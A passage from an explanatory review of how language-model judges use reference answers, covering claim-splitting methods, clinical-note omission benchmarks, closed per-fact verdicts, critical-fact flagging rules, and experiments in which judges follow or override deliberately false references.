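The more likely one is that the two checks conflict and the prompt gives no rule for combining them. For a partial answer, the check on the answer marks every claim as supported, while the check on the reference marks some points as missing. The tenant's summary would get four favorable rulings from the first check, and four favorable and two unfavorable rulings from the second. A judge that favors the side with more rulings would then have eight against two, instead of the four against two from the reference check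 alone.

Some model judges lean toward the answer that is ahead on more criteria, even when told not to decide that way. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the exact results of comparing two answers on five criteria. The prompt told the models to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on some criterion, and it ruled out majority voting. With reasoning turned off, the models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicting cases. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, 577 of the models' choices stayed with the same answer, and all of them favored the answer ahead on more criteria.

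Reasoning nearly eliminated this error when the rule was explicit, leaving 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. It helped less when no rule was given. GPT-6.1-sol, a strong reasoning model, then failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicting cases. These experiments compare two answers with each other, so they apply to Zhang's task only by analogy. However, Zhang's prompt for splitting both texts also left the judge to supply its own rule.

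Zhang's other results fit this explanation reasonably well. On TruthfulQA, the two checks agree because a misconception is both unsupported by the reference and a failure to cover it. Splitting both was the most accurate method there for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. On QAMPARI, the checks conflict as they do on ASQA, and splitting both did slightly worse than splitting only the reference. The difference was at most about a point, but the scores were so close to perfect that there was little room for a larger one.

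The other possible reason is that rulings made in the same call affect one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's rulings on criteria shown one at a time with its rulings on the same criteria shown in a single list. For medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same ruling both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the rulings matched in only 36% of the conversations. Random variation doesn't explain the differences, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. *RubricEval* (2026) also reports that judges are less accurate when they check a whole list in one call than when they check each item in its own call, though a single call is cheaper.

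Interference would also affect a judge that splits only the reference, since it too makes several rulings in one call. But splitting both texts adds a second set of rulings, so there are more chances for one ruling to influence another.

A developer can avoid both problems by running the two checks in separate calls and combining the results with a fixed rule. Yu and colleagues use one workflow to score precision against the whole reference answer and another to score coverage of the required points only. In their example about medical malpractice law in Minnesota, the reference supports four of an answer's six claims, for a precision score of 0.67, and the answer satisfies three of four required points, for a coverage score of 0.75. The separate scores show that the answer both makes unsupported claims and misses a required point.

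### Halved references and ordinary answers

Zhang's main result depends heavily on how the test answers were made. The complete answers were copies of the reference, which are easy to recognize, and every method graded at least 94% of them correctly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about false alarms on complete answers that are worded differently from the reference. The partial answers contained half of the reference's own list of short answers, so a judge that checks the reference point by point was doing almost exactly the task that defined the correct label. Zhang accepts this and treats the high scores as evidence that the method enforces strict completeness, not that it judges factual quality better.

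People don't always want a strictly complete answer. Zhang graded 60 of the answers by hand, including ten of the partial answers from ASQA, and judged nine of those ten to be fully supported. One question was when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The partial answer correctly gave December 6, 1865. The reference also gave the date on which Congress passed the amendment, which wasn't needed to answer the question.

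These looser labels changed the ranking of the methods. The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct by each standard.

| What the judge splits | Strict labels: Opus / GPT-4.1 / Gemini | Zhang's own labels: Opus / GPT-4.1 / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 53 / 49 / 48 | 54 / 54 / 55 |
| Neither | 55 / 50 / 50 | 52 / 53 / 53 |
| The reference | 59 / 56 / 55 | 50 / 51 / 52 |

By Zhang's own labels, splitting the answer moved ahead of splitting neither, and splitting the reference fell from first place to last. The sample is tiny, the top two methods differ by only one or two answers, and Zhang may have known the judges' verdicts while labeling. The reversal still makes sense, because when the reference contains more than the question requires, the judge that is best at finding omissions will also object most often to omissions that don't matter.

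To test ordinary answers as well, Zhang had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answer 50 ASQA questions and labeled all 100 answers complete without checking them. Judges that split the reference agreed with that label for only 19% (Opus), 23% (GPT-4.1) and 36% (Gemini) of the answers. When they split neither the reference nor the answer, the rates were 30%, 64% and 74%, respectively.

That apparently very high false alarm rate may include many answers that really were incomplete. ASQA's references cover several readings of each question, and a model that answers naturally will often choose one. The answers that Zhang shortened for comparison don't settle the matter. The program meant to keep only the first third of each answer left 25 of the 100 at full length, because it divided the text only where a space followed a period. Judges that split the reference called 75% to 78% of the 100 answers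 partial, including some of the 25 that hadn't been shortened.

Excessive strictness probably accounts for some of the rejections. Pradeep and colleagues found that models appeared stricter than human assessors in deciding whether an answer contained a point. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports the same for chess commentary. For 25 moves, two experts and a model judge checked how many of the key observations about the move each commentary covered. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.73 and 0.75, not far below the 0.84 between the two experts. But the judge's average coverage score was 0.33, lower than the experts' 0.41 and 0.47.

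Such strictness matters little when ranking answers, but it is a problem when grading is all-or-nothing. In Zhang's test, for example, a complete answer misses full marks if the grader wrongly judges even one point to be absent.

The legal answers in Yu and colleagues' study are better evidence on ordinary answers, because experts graded them and the references separated required points from helpful ones. Five models each answered 20 questions, and experienced US lawyers scored the answers for precision and coverage. The automated scores correlated with the lawyers' scores at 0.80 for coverage and 0.69 for precision. A combined score that gave more weight to coverage correlated at 0.78. When a judge read the same reference but gave a single score from 0 to 4, the correlation was only 0.35.

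That last comparison may not be entirely fair, because the lawyers gave single scores to a different set of answers, all from GPT-4o. Two other methods, GPTScore and G-Eval, had the same reference and also scored precision and coverage, and they reached 0.48 and 0.42. The lawyers also assessed coverage criterion by criterion, as the best method did, which may have brought its scores closer to theirs. Only one lawyer graded each answer. The result for RAGChecker bears on the 13th Amendment problem. This tool also splits both texts into claims but treats every claim as equally important. It reached only 0.38, so much of the benefit may come from identifying which points in the reference an answer needs.

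## Is it enough to show the judge a list of required facts?

The evidence so far suggests that a list is not enough. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge a list of the facts that a clinical note should contain, it became only slightly better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. It improved far more when it had to give a *closed verdict* on each fact, which is a separate ruling on whether that fact is present or absent. The list accounted for roughly a third of the gain and the closed verdicts for the rest. Even so, the best method in the study flagged little more than a third of the incomplete notes.

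A model compiled the list from the transcript of the consultation, without seeing the note, rather than from a conventional reference answer. The study therefore tests reference-guided grading indirectly. The judge still checks a text against a list of points, but this list is longer and less selective than an expert's reference would be.

### Notes with one known flaw

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. The usual automated check is a judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. To test whether these judges notice omissions, the researchers needed notes that lacked one known fact but were otherwise sound. They couldn't use clinicians' own notes unchanged, because an audit found significant discrepancies with the transcript in every one. Models therefore listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the note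 to match. The researchers then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered.

The evaluation set has 112 sound notes, 293 omission pairs and 202 commission pairs. Each pair consists of a flawed note and its sound counterpart. The set draws on actors, simulated encounters and scripted consultations, with no real patients.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. An allergy, for example, might appear in both the history and the plan. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In the evaluation set, 150 omissions are complete, 86 leave a fragment of the fact, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

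### Good at commissions, poor at omissions

The researchers built eight judges by combining three choices. Some prompts asked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, while others also asked whether the note left out anything important. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times with the results combined. All eight judges used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off.

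The main measure is *paired discrimination*, how often a judge scores the flawed note below its sound twin, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5. The eight judges ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Low omission scores are unsurprising for the four judges that weren't told to look for missing content, but the four that were told to still reached only 0.54 to 0.63.

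In practice a judge must decide whether to flag a single note, and the judges did worse at this than at comparing paired notes. The judge that was best at telling paired notes apart flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The yes-or-no judges that looked for missing content flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the sound ones.

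The commission pairs all came from an earlier round of construction, so differences in how the researchers made the pairs might explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it. The best of the eight judges also scored 0.83 on a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labeled the errors, all commissions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern with two of the eight prompts, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on commissions and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

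Human reviewers may not share this imbalance, though the evidence is thin. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, so only 25% to 35% addressed it. Only one physician fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The AI vendor OwnYourAI reports that two of the four errors were omissions, one concerning the risk of a blood clot and the other a dangerous complication of diabetes.

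The physicians therefore missed omissions and wrong statements about equally often. Two drafts of each kind are too few to establish much, and editing a reply is a different task from grading a note against a transcript. The result also doesn't contradict the research on omission neglect in people, since most of the physicians missed the omissions. They missed most of the other errors too, and 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy.

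### What did not help

Each of the three design choices helped a little. On average, asking about missing content and using a score instead of a yes-or-no answer each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05, and asking eight times raised it by about 0.04. None made the flags on single notes usable. Asking about missing content led the judges to flag more notes of both kinds, and switching to scores led them to flag fewer of both. DeLucia and colleagues saw much the same with medical answers.

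Rewording a prompt produced one real but small gain. The prompt for a judge from the researchers' own commercial product stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement lowered the share of omission notes that the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6% while the false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, but paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

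The researchers also tried automated prompt search with a program called GEPA. A model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt, and the program keeps the rewrites that score better. For a judge that scored the whole note, the winning prompt raised discrimination from 0.615 to 0.688 on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 consultations held back for a final test, the prompt raised discrimination by 0.004, far less than the judge's scores varied from run to run.

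During the searches, however, the judge ran without reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens, so it had no room to carry out a long procedure. One early search had produced a prompt that told the judge to go through the important facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. That prompt did badly under those limits, but it became one of the study's two best methods when the judge had room to reason.

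### Separating the list from the verdicts

The other successful method is a pipeline the researchers designed. In its basic version, one model reads only the transcript and lists about 39 facts. The judge then receives the note and the numbered list and marks every fact "present" or "absent" in one call.

The pipeline might work because the judge has a list of facts, or because it has to rule on each one. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a fact list to the prompt of an ordinary judge that still gave one overall score. The table shows paired discrimination on the 131 omission pairs from the held-back consultations.

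| What the judge does | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the note as a whole | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Scores the note as a whole, with the fact list in the prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Gives a closed verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

With reasoning off, showing the judge the list improved discrimination by 0.064, about 30% of the total improvement of 0.216. That share is a rough estimate, because the researchers ran the judge with the list only once, and the three runs without it ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The advantage of closed verdicts is more certain, since the lowest score in three runs with them was 0.771.

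Two other differences may have affected the comparison. The lists differed slightly, because a second model had trimmed the one in the prompt to about 38 facts. The judge that gave closed verdicts also worked without the transcript. The shorter input may have helped it, although being able to leave out the transcript is also a practical advantage of having a list.

The list alone may have done so little because the judge's scores were too coarse. Even with the list in its prompt, the judge used only four different scores for 198 notes. It might notice a missing allergy and still give the note a 9, the same score it gives the sound twin. With closed verdicts, the judge rules on the allergy separately, so the rest of the note can't outweigh the omission.

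Zhang's judges, by contrast, improved a great deal when the prompt told them to go through the reference, even though they still gave one overall verdict. But the partial answers they graded lacked about half of the expected content, and a gap that large is probably much easier to reflect in one verdict than a single missing fact out of 38.

The points on the list also have to be concrete. G-Eval, which scores a text on several general qualities, reached only 0.568 on omissions in the full evaluation set. A judge that wrote its own checklist of about 25 items for each consultation reached 0.647. A third method, which listed about 62 facts from the transcript and judged each one, reached 0.817. But on the held-back notes this third method scored 0.801, about the same as the pipeline with its 39 facts, so adding more facts seems to stop helping once a list is reasonably complete.

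### Does more reasoning do the same job?

Setting reasoning to high raised the ordinary judge's discrimination from 0.570 to 0.670, nearly halfway to the pipeline's score. The judge with the fact list rose from 0.634 to 0.699, but that comparison rests on one run per setting and is compatible with no gain. With both the list and high reasoning, the judge still scored almost 0.09 below closed verdicts without reasoning, and it cost about three times as much as the pipeline's checking step.

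The benefit also varied by prompt. A prompt that the researchers had written by hand to catch omissions, with eight worked examples, barely improved, from 0.635 to 0.649. The pipeline also seemed to work as well without reasoning. In an earlier test on 38 pairs, it scored 0.828 on omissions without reasoning and 0.813 with a medium amount.

Reasoning also didn't correct the imbalance, because the judges improved on commissions as well.

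### Why an average hides a missing fact

The closed verdicts still have to be combined into a decision about the whole note, and the obvious way is to compute coverage, the share of required facts that the note includes. This works tolerably for a short reference. In the lease example, omitting one of the six points lowers coverage by 17 percentage points, but when the reference has 38 facts, omitting one lowers it by only 2.6.

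Sound notes also fall short of full coverage, since they leave out or compress minor details. They averaged 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. Suppose one note lacks only the patient's drug allergy, so it covers 37 of 38 facts, or 97.4%. Another lacks two trivial details and covers 36, or 94.7%. Any cutoff low enough to pass the second note also passes the one missing the allergy.

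Weighting the facts was not enough to solve this. The pipeline's score already counted a critical fact four times as much as a peripheral one, but dozens of other facts still diluted its effect on the total.

The researchers got better results by dropping the average and flagging a note if any critical fact was absent. On the held-back notes, this rule flagged 20.6% of those with an omission and 2.1% of the sound ones. With the same verdicts and the same false alarm rate, a cutoff on the average score flagged only 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The researchers devised the rule after seeing these results, which could make it look better than it is, but it also flagged 27.8% of the 162 omission notes they had not used in devising it.

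### Long lists need grades of importance

The rule works only if someone has decided which facts are critical. The method with 62 facts, modeled loosely on the widely used open-source evaluation library RAGAS, did not include that step. It flagged any note that did not fully cover the list, including 98.7% of the sound notes.

A long list makes this almost inevitable. If a sound note had a 93% chance of containing each fact, independently of the others, it would contain all 62 only about 1% of the time. The basic pipeline's shorter list had the same problem, and would have flagged 72.3% of sound notes if one missing fact were enough to flag a note. The verdicts were informative, with a discrimination of 0.817, but the all-or-nothing rule wasted that information.

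The full pipeline therefore adds a model that removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest with a written rubric. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change what a clinician does next or remove a safety net. It is supporting if the error would only weaken the record, and peripheral otherwise. If a fact could fit two grades, the model assigns the lower one.

The rubric made grades much more consistent. Agreement between two models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.18 without the rubric and 0.66 with it. Some of the increase may be because the second test also used a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

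Consistent grades can still be too harsh. With the rubric, one model rated 64% of the details critical, up from 51% without it. A physician co-author graded ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags, without seeing the model's grades, and rated only one critical. After reading the model's explanations, the physician accepted six as critical. All ten still seemed worth recording, so the flags pointed to real gaps even where "critical" was too strong.

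The results depend heavily on which facts the rule covers. When the researchers extended it to supporting facts, it flagged 59.0% of the notes with an omission, but also 35.7% of the sound ones.

### Two methods that partly work

The table compares the two successful methods with the best of the original eight judges on the full evaluation set. The "evolved prompt" is the one from the early prompt search, now run with high reasoning. It flags any note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

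| | Best of the eight | Pipeline with the critical-fact rule | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.634 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, commissions | 0.939 | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.036 | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The evolved prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline but raises more false alarms. Both do better when the missing fact is critical; the pipeline flagged 39.7% of those notes and the evolved prompt flagged 58.9%. The pipeline's flags also include the missing fact and a quote from the transcript, so a clinician knows what to check. One run of the evolved prompt costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline, but its results require three runs per note, which would cost about a third as much.

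The pipeline is weak at catching errors of commission because an invented finding doesn't remove any listed fact and so doesn't lower coverage. Anyone using it would need a separate check for precision.

Grading the facts for severity accounts for 71% of the pipeline's cost. A conventional reference answer might avoid most of that expense, because an expert can mark its vital points once, as the lawyer might for the lease, and use it to grade every answer to the same question. Each consultation, however, needs a new list. Fox and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest that a reference with its vital points marked would be more useful to a judge than a longer one without marks.

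The advantage of closed verdicts also depends on the judge model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simply scored each note for faithfulness and completeness, and any score below 10 counted as a flag, it flagged 44.9% of the notes with an omission and 9.6% of the sound ones. It caught more omissions than either successful method did with GPT-5.4, but it also raised more false alarms. The researchers chose this cutoff after seeing the scores and warn that it may not work on other notes. The evolved prompt's cutoff has a similar weakness because they chose it using the first run's results.

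On the held-back notes, the researchers compared the plain Gemini judge with the pipeline using Gemini for its closed verdicts. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, the plain judge flagged 16.5% of the notes with an omission and the pipeline flagged 22.1%, a fairly small difference. The gap in paired discrimination remained wide, with the plain judge scoring 0.67 and the basic pipeline about 0.80. Better judges may reduce the practical benefit of closed verdicts without eliminating it.

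### Did the test favor the pipeline?

The most serious objection to the study is that it may be circular. To build the benchmark, models listed the facts in a transcript, and the researchers removed one from the note. The pipeline also lists the facts in the transcript and looks for one missing from the note. Some of the same models did both jobs. The pipeline might therefore have won because it resembles the procedure that created the right answers.

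Fox and colleagues reply with three pieces of evidence. The 62-fact method used different prompts, and a different model drew up its list, yet it discriminated as well as the pipeline. The procedure for listing facts also recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had already written down for 27 of the scripted consultations. Finally, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time. One of these notes omitted an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and the judge had passed it in all three runs.

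This evidence makes it unlikely that the pipeline won because of shared prompts or shared models, but it answers only part of the objection. The 62-fact method also lists facts from the transcript, so it has the same structural advantage. The physician judged whether a particular fact was in the note, which tests the accuracy of the verdict but not whether a good note needed that fact. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that no independent clinicians have confirmed that the omissions they report are documentation failures.

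The physician was also the study's lead author and had designed the pipeline. The study was carried out at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the authors disclose this interest. They have released the benchmark, prompts and judgments, so other researchers can check most of the results. An independent clinician graded 12 findings with the severity rubric and matched the existing grade on 9, but nobody outside the author group has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

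### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed when the main statement of a fact was missing but the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline with the critical-fact rule flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The evolved prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, close to its false alarm rate on sound notes.

Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. Under the basic pipeline's prompt, a fact counted as present even if it appeared in an unexpected section, so by that standard the judge was right to pass these notes. The researchers respond that readers can still miss a fact in the wrong place. A doctor who looks only at the allergy section won't see an allergy that the note mentions only in the plan. Across the whole collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one in 55 of 61 cases.

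This is closer to misplacing a fact than omitting it, and the researchers suggest measuring coverage section by section to catch it. A tenant might have the same trouble with a long lease summary that mentioned the early-departure penalty only under the deposit and not in the section on ending the lease.

### Thresholds change on real notes

The researchers also tested the judges on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. The notes came from *One note in three* (2026), an audit by the same project. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no problem in the other 174.

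With the benchmark's thresholds, both methods flagged far more notes, both with and without a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others, while the evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. The best of the original eight judges flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, and its false alarm rate changed less.

The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark, although it checked about the same number of facts. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the audit missed or excluded as too minor.

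A developer would still have to reset the thresholds on local notes before using either method. When the researchers reset the evolved prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. They chose the new threshold on the same notes they used to measure it, so those figures are probably optimistic. They did not reset the pipeline's rule. One threshold may not suit every product, because at its original setting the evolved prompt flagged from 30% to 71% of apparently sound notes across the three scribes.

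The content of the pipeline's flags was more reliable than its thresholds. The pipeline flagged 45 of the notes with a confirmed omission, and 34 of those had a flag that appeared to describe the same missing fact as the audit, judging by the overlap in wording.

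## Does a judge follow the reference answer it is given?

Judges usually follow a correct reference, and they make far fewer mistakes with one than without. But many judges overrule a reference that contradicts the answer they would have given. In one experiment with deliberately false reference answers to science questions, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference, while GPT-5 rejected about 1%.

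The studies in this area tested whether judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or whether they prefer the same answers as people do. None reports separately how often judges notice omissions, and improvement on either test doesn't establish that judges notice more of them. A judge that reliably compares a final number with an answer key may still overlook that a lease summary leaves out a clause.

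### Early evidence from math answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reference-guided grading in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had noticed that GPT-4 sometimes approved wrong answers to elementary math problems that it could solve when asked separately, seemingly because the answers under review misled it.

GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to 10 math questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Two weaker models had written the answers, and GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 cases. With the ordinary prompt, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of them. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

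GPT-4 wrote the reference solution itself before it saw the answers, so the reference added no expert knowledge. The gain probably came from keeping the solution separate from the answers, because GPT-4 often repeated their mistakes when it solved the problem with them in view. The pipeline for clinical notes had a similar safeguard, because the model that listed the facts never saw the note.

Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the test measured only correctness. It also didn't show what happens when the judge can't solve the problem. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the GPT-4 references for MT-Bench's 40 math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference contained a sign error and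 gave the area as 0, with the conclusion that the triangle did not exist.

### How much a correct reference helps

Krumdick and colleagues corrected the faulty references and added 160 new business and finance questions with human-written solutions. Six models answered all 200 questions, and analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the rest.

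The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the analysts when it graded one answer at a time. The measure is again Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers separated the questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Judge was right: human reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Judge was wrong: human reference |
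|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges graded at close to chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A human-written reference improved their grading both on these questions and on the ones they could answer, but much more on the ones they had got wrong.

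A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached 0.54 and 0.56 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 and 0.13 with its own. The comparison is rough because the two models got different questions wrong. Qwen's advantage also depended on the task. When the judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair, GPT-4o with its own references did better than Qwen on the questions GPT-4o could answer (0.86 against 0.78), but far worse on the others (0.16 against 0.63).

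The study probably overstates the benefit of human references, because the analysts whose marks were compared with the judge's had used the same references. This matters little when the answer is a number that anyone can check, as in many of these questions, but it would matter much more if the reference were a lawyer's opinion about which clauses a summary needs.

References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked worked almost as well as human-written ones. Wrong references led the judges to reject many correct answers, but completely unrelated ones did not, perhaps because a judge can easily see that they are irrelevant. A reference with a small error can therefore do more harm than no reference.

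These judges graded only correctness. The analysts marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, but the study did not record whether an answer left something out.

### Generous grades without a reference

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) also tested judges in three languages and found that, without a reference, they tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the judges' correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings.

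That figure is a maximum, and a reversed verdict isn't necessarily a better one. But where the researchers had human annotations, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts. The researchers recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without references. Their study, too, concerns correctness.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests that the leniency arises because most answers look strong in isolation. Across 12 judges and 5,000 prompts, ratings given without a reference clustered near the top of the scale. The students who rated a car more highly when they saw its description alone made a similar error. If the comparison holds, a reference should also help judges notice omissions, but the paper measured only how consistent and well spread the ratings were.

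A judge with a reference answer can still misgrade, even when it only has to compare an answer with a key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), judges graded 4,530 answers to numerical questions about solar-cell materials. With the key, the open model Qwen3-14B agreed with the computed verdicts 88.4% of the time, but accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. Without the key, neither this judge nor a smaller one could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones.

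Some of the measured benefit can also come from how the test was built. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving the judge a reference raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. The correct answers in that test repeated the reference, which made them easy for the judge to pass. In summarization, a reference led the judge to flag correct sentences.

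### References that contradict the judge

These comparisons don't show whether a judge follows the reference or already agrees with it. If the reference says that Paris is the capital of France, a judge that ignores it will give the same verdicts as one that follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, separated the two cases by replacing correct references with false ones.

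They took short factual questions from four datasets and altered each reference in one of two main ways. A *random swap* replaced it with an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from a different question. A *plausible swap* replaced it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For example, where the original reference says Iceland is made up of a series of volcanoes, the plausible swap says glaciers.

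The researchers then wrote two full-sentence answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. The judge graded each answer against each reference. Its instructions were to grade by the reference, so when given the false one it should have accepted "glaciers" and rejected "volcanoes".

The table shows the accuracy of five of the 13 judges, first with the original reference and then with the swapped one. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains questions about people and other named things.

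| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 99.7 → 99.3 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 99.7 → 97.8 |
| Qwen3 30B without reasoning | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 99.5 → 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 98.0 → 70.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 99.2 → 85.7 |

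After a random swap on SciQ, GPT-4o rejected most answers whether or not they matched the reference. It correctly rejected 85.5% of the true answers, which didn't match the swapped reference, but it also rejected 86% of the answers that did match. A judge that rejected every answer would get about the same score, 50%. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge.

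Other judges departed from the reference in the opposite direction. On the same questions, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted about 77% of the true answers even though they contradicted the reference. This pattern lets through answers that the reference rules out, whereas GPT-4o's produces false alarms.

Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges are vulnerable, but GPT-5 lost less than three points in every comparison. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning helped Qwen3 30B a lot, but even with reasoning, the much smaller Qwen3 4B lost 40 points on SciQ after a random swap. The experiment didn't include the leading judges of late 2026, which may well follow references at least as closely as GPT-5.

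Several results suggest that the problem is caused by the judges' own beliefs, meaning the answers they give when asked the question without a reference. The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared when the reference was replaced with the judge's own wrong answer. The loss was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a model presumably has weaker beliefs.

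### Prompts that tell the judge to obey

The researchers tried to fix the problem by changing GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy the judge lost when they swapped the reference, averaged over the four datasets.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Given examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
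| Told to reason first | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Told to reason first, majority of several runs | 41.1 | 5.7 |

Telling the judge explicitly to rely only on the reference was the only change that reduced the loss for both kinds of swap on every dataset, but the loss after random swaps was still 24 points. Having the judge reason first reduced the loss after plausible swaps but increased the loss after random swaps on three of the four datasets.

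The written reasoning suggests why. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had graded correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly after reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o explicitly overrode the reference in its reasoning. One false reference named Bing Russell, not Shere Khan, as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the answer repeated the reference but that the reference was incorrect, and it marked the answer wrong.

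Random swaps are a harsh test because no developer would knowingly use Bing Russell as a reference. The plausible swaps are closer to real conflicts, such as a fact that has changed since the judge's training or a rule that differs between regions. For those, reasoning first seems better. Adding an explicit instruction might help further, but the researchers don't report results for that combination.

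Overruling a reference may not always be a failure. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule a wrong reference and so grade the answer correctly, although most of the judges' departures from wrong references were reasoning errors. Whether a developer should want this depends on whether the judge or the person who wrote the reference is more likely to be right. A strong judge may catch a mistake in a reference on general knowledge, but if the question is about a particular lease, the lawyer has read the document and the judge has only general information about leases.

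Suppose the lease charges six months' rent for leaving early, and the lawyer's reference records this. A judge that learned in training that two months is typical might fail an accurate summary. Closed verdicts may make this error less likely, because the judge only has to decide whether the summary mentions a six-month penalty, not whether the penalty is believable. Lee and colleagues did not test questions of this kind. Their experiment uses short factual answers, each right or wrong as a whole, so it measures whether judges follow a reference, not whether they detect omissions.

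A developer can look for conflicts in advance by having the judge answer each question without the reference, then having a person review the items where the judge's answer and the reference disagree. Some of those disagreements will come from errors in the reference, which the developer can correct. The judge is most likely to ignore the reference on the remaining items.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

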